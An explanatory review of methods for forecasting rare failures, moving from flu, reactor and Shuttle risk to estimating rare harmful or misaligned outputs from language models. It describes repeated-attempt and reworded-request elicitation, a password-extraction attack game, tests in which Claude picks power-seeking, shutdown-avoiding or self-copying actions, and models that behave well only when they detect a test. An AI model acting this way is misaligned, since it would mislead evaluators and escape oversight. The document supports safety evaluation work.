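Such tests are scarce. Kandula and colleagues note that statistical models tend to lose their advantage in unusual flu seasons. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, judge that statistical models do only slightly better than mechanistic ones for flu and dengue. They add that mechanistic models may be more useful for new outbreaks, which have little history to learn from. When chikungunya, another mosquito-borne disease, reached the Americas, a model that used both a mechanism and very few parameters won a forecasting challenge. It assumed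 that the rate of new cases would rise and then fall along a parabola as total cases grew, which approximates a standard model of transmission.

Mechanistic models have also been more accurate for a rare disease. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, they consistently forecast cases one to six months ahead better than ARIMA models did, partly because the ARIMA forecasts covered too wide a range. But the mechanistic forecasts were much too low for an unusual peak in February 2008.

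A large dataset did not guarantee accuracy either. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, did well at first and then failed so badly that Google withdrew it. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that a forecast using only the CDC's most recent flu figure had roughly half the error of Google's estimates over about eight years. The previous-rate baseline for AI systems uses the same method. Lauer and colleagues add that critics of Google Flu Trends mostly blamed the way Google selected and handled the data, and that later models have used searches to make small but consistent improvements in accuracy.

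### A dispute over the correct model in ecology

In all of these comparisons, the mechanistic models may have had the wrong form. Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara removed that possibility in 2013 by simulating animal populations from known equations. They added noise, fitted the same equations to the noisy data, and compared the forecasts with those of a model-free method, which finds past periods that resemble the present and assumes that events will unfold similarly. The model-free forecasts were more accurate, both on the simulated data and on data from laboratory experiments.

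Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann replied that the fitting method had caused the problem. The simulated populations were chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting numbers soon led to very different outcomes. This makes it hard to find the right parameters by matching one long simulated series to the data. Hartig and Dormann found that the true model was more accurate when it was fitted with a better method. Perretti and colleagues answered that ecologists never have the true model in practice.

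Both arguments apply to AI. Knowing how a harm comes about is of little use if the forecaster cannot estimate the model's parameters, but one mechanistic model's poor result may come from the estimation method. Very simple forecasts can also be the most accurate for real populations. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites a study of wild animals in which using the latest observation as the forecast was most accurate.

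### Reactors, the Space Shuttle and terrorism

In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk model of nuclear power plants. Its analysts traced the chains of equipment failures and operator errors that could melt the core at two American reactors, and estimated the probability of each chain. Their overall estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year).

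By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, 0.7 core melts would be expected in that time. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted the cores of five reactors in whole or part. On that record, the estimate was too low by a factor of about four counting accidents, or seven counting reactors. But the analysts had not modelled a Soviet reactor or a Japanese tsunami. American reactors have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 18%, so the American record is too short to show whether the estimate was accurate.

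The study succeeded more clearly at identifying how an accident might happen. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation.

Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported these figures along with a simple base rate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and considered 1 in 50 reasonable for a mature solid-fuel rocket.

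NASA later lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A solid-fuel booster caused one loss, and each flight used two boosters, so the boosters failed once in 270 uses. The officer's base rate was too high by a factor of about 5, and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The managers had relied on engineering judgment, so their error reflects excessive optimism and is not evidence against mechanistic models.

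The Shuttle's two losses are enough to settle some disagreements about its risk. They were about 260,000 times as likely if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000. But they were almost equally likely at 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, so the record can't show which of those is closer to the truth. It is also a weak test of the detailed risk models that NASA adopted after Challenger. A 1995 model put the risk at about 1 in 145, and the Shuttle then flew about 70 more times, with one loss. If the model was right, the chance of at least one loss in those flights was 38%.

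Forecasters have used simple tail models to estimate the probability of large terrorist attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 during those years. This implies that between 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 31,000 deadly attacks would be that large. The probability it forecast for the following decade was not significantly different from the historical one.

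The main formula is a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x⁻ᵃ above some minimum size. Each tenfold increase in x divides that share by 10ᵃ. The forecaster has to choose the minimum size and estimate the exponent a. A higher minimum excludes small attacks that may follow a different pattern, but it leaves fewer attacks from which to estimate a.

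Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned how best to model the largest terrorist attacks and whether attacks are independent. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accept that different formulas can fit the data reasonably well yet give different estimates for the largest attacks. They argue that simple formulas offer some protection against overfitting, particularly when a high minimum attack size leaves few attacks to fit. They also prefer the power law because it was the only candidate with published explanations of how the pattern could arise. Knowledge of a possible mechanism thus helped them choose a simple model without simulating terrorism in detail.

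Outcomes provide little evidence about whether their forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of such an attack within ten years, another gives 10%, and there is no attack. If each forecaster started with a 50% chance of being the one who is right, the first forecaster's chance falls only to about 44%.

### What carries over to rare failures

A good record on ordinary outcomes is weak evidence that a model will forecast rare ones well. Barham and Grooms (2018), in *An eddifying Stommel model*, simulated the flow of heat and salt between two parts of an ocean, including the effect of small eddies. They then replaced the eddies with random noise that followed a bell curve. The simplified model reproduced the usual amount of variation but gave the wrong probabilities for rare events. In a second version, the ocean could settle into either of two stable states. The simplified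 model spent about the right share of time in each state but switched between them too rarely. A developer who checked only a chatbot's average behaviour could miss either kind of error.

This result is a reason to be cautious about simplification, but it does not show that a detailed model would have done better in practice. Barham and Grooms knew the true equations because they had written them, whereas forecasters of AI failures would have to estimate theirs and would face the difficulties that Perretti and colleagues encountered.

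The benefit of combining forecasts is more likely to carry over to AI, unless the models make the same errors. Combining helped in the M4 competition and in flu and dengue forecasting, which used different data and scoring methods. The 27% increase in error from complexity is much less likely to apply, because complex models can outperform simple ones when they have enough related data, as in M5. Developers seldom have such data for failures that have occurred only a few times, so a simple baseline is hard to beat in those cases.

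The number of outcomes needed to compare two forecasts depends on how far apart they are. If one forecast rate is r times the other and the higher one is correct, each expected failure adds on average

ln r − (1 − 1/r)

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 from an even start takes about two failures if the forecasts differ by a factor of 10, and about 16 if they differ by a factor of 2. Reactors and Shuttles have produced enough accidents for the first kind of comparison but not for the second.

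For many kinds of failure, AI developers have more outcomes to learn from than the reactor analysts had. A developer can sample 1.6 million answers from a chatbot before release, and if the chatbot misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, that sample will contain about 16 failures. For a harm so serious that one case would be a disaster, developers have as few outcomes to learn from as the reactor analysts had.

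## Forecasting rare outputs by sampling a language model

A developer can give a language model the same query thousands of times to find out how often it produces a harmful answer, whereas a reactor analyst can't rerun a near miss to find out how often it would have become an accident. A query that the model nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries. This rate, called the query's elicitation probability, measures how dangerous the query is even if an ordinary test never produces the harm.

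### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the results of a much larger number of queries, in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query. The test usually has between 100 and 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 for a probability of 1 in a million, −2.2 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.4 for 50%.
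3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score above each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. Then fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × score + b.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

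The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample can approach only three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and they call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. In a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above a large x is approximately

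e^(−(x − μ)/β).

The logarithm of this share is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

The theorem does not determine which of the three shapes applies to a particular chatbot. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with training. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is a little like training a model for longer, and researchers have found that a language model's error falls in a straight line against the amount of training on logarithmic scales.

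The theorem also doesn't determine how far into the tail a forecaster must go before the line becomes accurate. The maximum of a sample from a bell curve does approach the Gumbel shape, but slowly. On a bell curve, 1 value in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 1 in 1,000 is more than 3.09. A line through those two points gives 4.62 for 1 in 100,000, but the true figure is 4.26.

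Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, giving −2.67 for the top query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the top query in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. If the exponents themselves followed a straight line, they would go from −6 to −4 to −2 to 0, and the top query in 100,000 would have a probability of 100%.

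Small changes in the test results have a large effect on this forecast. If the top query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top query in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk from the same line:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, such as the 1.7% in the example.
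- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, the line reaches 10% at the top query in about 2.6 million, so about 1 query in 2.6 million would produce the harm at least a tenth of the time.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n queries once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for the riskiest ones. In the example it is a little over 10% for 100,000 queries, much higher than the worst-query risk, because the probabilities of many less risky queries add up.

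### Tests against a bell curve

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that each model would write a specific harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the network.

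They compared the line with a bell curve fitted to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to treating −ln p as log-normal. The table gives the average log error of each.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, these errors amount to a factor of about 50 for the line and 250 for the bell curve. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

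Across all test sizes, 72% of the line's worst-query forecasts were that close. For the average log error to be 1.7, the other 28% must have had an average log error of at least 3.4, or a factor of about 2,500. A developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

The bell curve did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the scores of the riskiest queries produces a very large error in the estimate of how common such queries are. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the bell curve's log error for behaviour frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the line's fell slightly. This is consistent with most of the bell curve's error being bias, which more data does not reduce.

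The line needs a test large enough that the ten highest scores lie in the tail. In a test of 100 queries, those ten scores are a tenth of the data. When Jones and colleagues used 100 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000, the bell curve was slightly more accurate, with a log error of 2.10 compared with 2.15 for the line. With 1,000 queries, the line was more accurate, at 1.29 compared with 2.03.

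In a second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. On individual questions, the line's average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The line's average error was 0.07 and the bell curve's was 0.06, but the line had the smaller log error, 0.10 compared with 0.14.

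Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment, in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 if they had assumed that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test. They kept only substances for which each of 100 initial queries produced the keyword less than half the time. With 100 to 500 answers per query, they could not measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 in 500, so this result provides little evidence about rarer answers.

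Both methods are simple, with two fitted parameters each and no explanation of why a model misbehaves. The line was usually more accurate, even though it used only ten data points, because the hundreds of ordinary queries that determine the bell curve carry little information about the riskiest ones. The experiments therefore support choosing data from the tail, but they don't test whether a mechanistic model would have done better.

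### Where the line fails

The longest forecast in these experiments went from 100 queries to 100,000, which is three orders of magnitude. To forecast a day's use of ChatGPT from a test of 1,000 queries, a developer would have to extend the line by more than six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also did not test the method under distribution shift.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts from chatbot conversations that a filter had marked as toxic. They calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

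Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of such a forecast into three parts, one of which is noise in the highest test scores. With ten scores and the usual estimates of how rare each one is, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, even if the tail is exactly straight. This bias may help explain the slight overestimates that Jones and colleagues noticed in one of their experiments.

Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if risky queries become rarer faster than the line implies, as on a bell curve, and too low if they become rarer more slowly.

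The last part arises when the test is missing a rare kind of query, and it always makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately persuasive, but 0.32% were much more effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a larger set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and no choice of curve can correct the forecast because the test has no information about the missing kind. When they took test prompts only from the mildest type and later prompts from the other types, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

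They fixed this by changing the model so that the line fit it. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, a version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

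This kind of training needs a safeguard, because it can also correct a forecast that was too low by making the model more dangerous. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved greatly while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The training also requires examples of the rare prompts, so it can't protect against an attack that nobody has thought of.

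### Importance sampling

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a chatbot can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Estimating the total probability of all these wordings by ordinary sampling takes many samples. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and correcting for the difference. For a language model, the tester samples answers from an altered version that gives harmful answers more readily. Each answer x then gets a weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it and q(x) is the probability that the altered model would. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

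(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 100 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is (50 × 1/5,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a million answers to be as accurate.

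The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. In practice the saving is smaller than in this example, because there are many possible harmful answers with different weights. If the altered model rarely gives a type of harmful answer that the original gives more often, most samples will miss that type and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally a sample will include it with a very large weight, making the estimate much too high.

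Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the altered model with the original and searching for the blend that gave the most stable estimates. They tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also applied it to flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest when the misbehaviour was rarest.

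More sampling can change which model looks safer. With one answer per request, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time. Llama looked slightly safer at intermediate numbers of samples, but the order reversed at about 1,000. After 10,000 samples per request, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests, and Llama to 74%. A regulator who compares models by one answer per request could therefore prefer the one that is easier to misuse by asking repeatedly.

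Angell and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by having another chatbot rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Estimates as low as 5 in a trillion are uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm them. However, ordinary sampling did find harmful answers sooner for the rewrites with the highest estimates.

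Because wording has such a large effect, a forecast for new queries has to use the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests and used it to forecast the results for the other 70%. The forecasts closely matched the results at a range of thresholds. This was an easy test, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and contained other rewrites of the same requests.

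Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots. Errors by the automated judge that decides which answers are harmful also carry over into the estimates. But the method shows that extra structure need not add bias, because the importance weights correct for the difference between the altered model and the original, even when the altered model describes the original poorly.

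Importance sampling also combines well with the Gumbel-tail method, since it can supply the elicitation probabilities to which Jones and colleagues fit their line. Other researchers have applied importance sampling to inputs instead of answers, in small models whose internal workings they could examine.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

A determined user can send the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.5, this chance is 0.2% after nine attempts and practically zero after 99.

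Experiments with many requests had found a much slower decline on average. The share of requests that had not yet succeeded after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why by reanalysing data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts given to several chatbots. For each problem or prompt, failures fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average fell more slowly because a few had extremely low success probabilities and accounted for most of the failures that remained after many attempts.

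A simple case shows how this happens. If the success probabilities of different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

This is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99, so it follows a power law with b = 1. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on using a fixed computing budget efficiently, derives the same relationship.

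The explanation also accounts for an exception. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely difficult prompts to slow the decline.

Forecasters usually predict the effect of more attempts by plotting the logarithm of average success against the logarithm of k, the number of attempts, and extending a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success probabilities of individual prompts and calculated the average from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the straight line's relative error in estimating the exponent. Matching that accuracy with the straight line took 100 to 10,000 times as many samples.

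In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts on real data and found problems with both approaches. The points on the straight-line plot are not independent, because they all come from the same samples. A power law may also not appear until k is large. For example, suppose the share of prompts that have not worked after k attempts is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.2. A line through the values at one and ten attempts looks like a power law with an exponent close to 1. By 10,000 attempts the second term dominates, and the line's forecast of this share is about 14 times too low, so it overstates how many prompts will have worked.

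Schaeffer's method sorted the measured success rates into bins, and its wide bins for small values biased the fitted distribution towards zero. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, replaced it with a beta-binomial model. This model assumes that the prompts' success probabilities follow a two-parameter beta distribution, and that the number of successes for each prompt is a random draw given its probability. Under this model, no successes in 50 tries is evidence that a prompt's success probability is low, but doesn't imply that it is zero.

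They fitted the model to 10,000 samples in total, spread across a set of prompts, and compared its forecasts with 10,000 held-out samples for each prompt. The forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the earlier methods for every language model, sampling budget and number of attempts they tried. Adding a third parameter, which set a maximum success probability, did not improve the predictions. The forecasts were thus accurate because the model correctly described how the data arise, without extra parameters.

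These forecasts predict the outcome of many attempts at every prompt, which depends on the prompts that are hardest to exploit. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the worst outcome among many new queries, which depends on the easiest ones to exploit. A good fit at one end of the distribution is no evidence of a good fit at the other. The beta-binomial model also assumes that each attempt at a given prompt has the same chance of success, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures.

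### Dividing an event into steps

When an event is too rare to observe directly, a tester can divide it into a series of more likely steps and multiply their probabilities. Engineers use one version, subset simulation, to estimate the chance of structural failures. A computer generates random cases, keeps the most severe tenth, and generates new cases similar to those. It repeats this until some cases are severe enough to count as failures. If it keeps the most severe tenth three times and 20% of the final set are failures, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

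Eshra and colleagues applied this method to language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the models' internals. They estimated how often the models would produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 test prompts. They generated the prompts by turning random numbers into text, so the estimates can be used to compare models under the same conditions but not to forecast how often users would get such answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method and proposes using its results as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

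Subset simulation takes its steps from the measured severity of the outcomes, so nobody has to say how the event comes about. The milestone method, which Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 for testing dangerous capabilities in AI agents, requires an analyst to write down the steps. An agent is a language model that can run programs and use other tools over many turns. If a task has n milestones, the estimated chance of success is

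P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

The tester measures each factor by starting the agent from a point where it has already completed the earlier milestones. The factors form a short, fully measured causal chain, one of the few that researchers have checked against outcomes.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) proved that the milestone estimate has no more variance than an estimate from complete runs if each milestone gets as many trials as there are complete runs. For a task with three milestones, each with a probability of 1 in 10, a hundred trials of each milestone give a relative error of about 50%, while a hundred complete runs give one of more than 300%.

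Højmark and colleagues then compared forecasts with outcomes on ten tasks, such as debugging a program or solving a series of puzzles, for GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Each task had between two and eight milestones, and they ran 100 trials of each milestone and 100 complete runs. Nine of the ten success rates fell within the forecasts' 97.5% intervals when they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, but only three did when they counted any run with the right final answer.

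All ten forecasts were too low by this second standard. Eight were off by less than a factor of 1.7. In a puzzle hunt with five milestones, the agent succeeded 79% of the time and the forecast was 39%. The largest error, a factor of 30, was for the task with the lowest success rate, a programming task that the agent completed 3% of the time, compared with a forecast of 0.1%. The size of that error is uncertain because the 3% is based on only three successful runs.

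The forecasts were too low because agents sometimes reached the right answer by a pathway the chain omitted, either skipping a milestone or taking the milestones in a different order. This agrees with the prediction that such omissions produce underestimates. The tasks were also unusually favourable to the method, because Højmark and colleagues had chosen ones in which each step depended on the last. They expect larger errors in complex work with many valid ways to proceed, such as repairing a large program.

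The same study tested Phuong's other method, in which a human expert helps the agent. At each step, the agent proposes 16 possible actions, ranked by how likely it is to choose them, and the expert picks the first useful one. If that action is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This is a form of importance sampling with the wrong weights. Even if the agent's first choice is right, the factor is only 1/2. On a task with eight very easy steps, the method estimated a 0.4% chance of success, which is about (1/2)⁸, while the agent succeeded 96% of the time. Across the ten tasks, the estimates had little relation to actual success.

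### From one attempt to many

A milestone estimate applies to a single attempt, but an agent in use may make thousands. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a milestone test with no successes implies for a long series of attempts. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose a task has k milestones and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

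Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to a four-milestone task from Phuong's study, in which two early Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

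The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task carry a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 1,200 failures in a row if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. When failures erase progress, a test that used only complete runs would need roughly 37 billion of them, because the chance of success per run would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion. The reduction from 37 billion to 1,200 comes entirely from assumptions about how the task works.

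One assumption is that the agent must pass every milestone in order, which did not hold in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues. Another is that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this second assumption. It may fail if the agent improves with practice or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the tester prepared.

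Attempts may also share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of having acquired a skill that lets it pass both milestones of a task every time, and without the skill it always fails both. Testing the milestones separately, with a fresh agent each time, would find a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10%.

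## Estimating rare outputs from a model's internal workings

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps gives the right answer only if the forecaster knows how the steps depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to estimate the risk of catastrophic AI behaviour, hopes to learn this from the neural network itself, since developers can read all of its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

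An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how much work this could save. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to see each condition once. Estimating the probability of catastrophe to within about 10% would take 900 million inputs if the tester measured each condition separately, compared with 10²⁰ if the tester counted catastrophes.

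The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If one input in a trillion meets all three, the true rate is a million times the estimate, and 900 million random inputs would almost certainly not include such a case. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from studying how the network works.

Knowing a model's internals might also help if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining a distribution of inputs so broad that every situation the model could encounter in use has at least a tiny probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over that distribution. That chance could be far too small to measure by sampling. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model could not produce one by accident.

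### The matching sampling principle

If a tester averages a network's outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that some estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation, a formal description of that structure that is at most about as long as the list of weights. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and people may find it as hard to understand as the network itself.

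The argument for the principle is that large regularities have reasons. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs when a rough calculation predicts 50%. With so many possible inputs, the difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same input, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

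An estimator that only matches sampling's accuracy would not be good enough for rare events. If an output has a probability of 1 in a billion, 65,536 samples give a typical error of about 1.2 in 10 million, which is about 120 times the probability itself. An estimator with the same error could not distinguish the event from an impossible one. But ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

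In its simplest form, the principle is trivially true, because the explanation could just contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A good explanation might also exist without anyone being able to find it, so a stronger version of the principle has a second algorithm build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training.

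The estimator also can't check whether the explanation is true. ARC accepts this because the stronger version would still guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. In a version that requires checking, the time allowed is proportional to the number of weights, and a chatbot has billions of them.

Nobody has yet defined "mechanistic" precisely, so researchers can't prove or refute the principle in general. ARC informally calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces its answer and does not assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. If a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried, a sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern and a default guess of zero would use 1 for those hundred inputs and zero for all the others, so its estimate would be almost zero. Researchers can still test the principle on particular problems, and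 ARC reports matching sampling on a few, such as estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of many random planes.

### A comparison on small language models

Wu and Hilton made the first controlled comparison of such methods on language models. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two and four layers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so each input had exactly one output. The rare event was the model outputting a particular target token.

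They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled Spanish words. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target. The measurements are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 50%.

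Two of the four methods search for inputs that produce the target, then use importance sampling to correct for oversampling those inputs. One chooses the token at each position independently, favouring tokens that tend to increase the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that increase the logit, so it can find tokens that increase it only in combination.

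The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activations or logits on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses it to estimate how often the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works in four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activations before the logits, a list of 512 numbers for each input.
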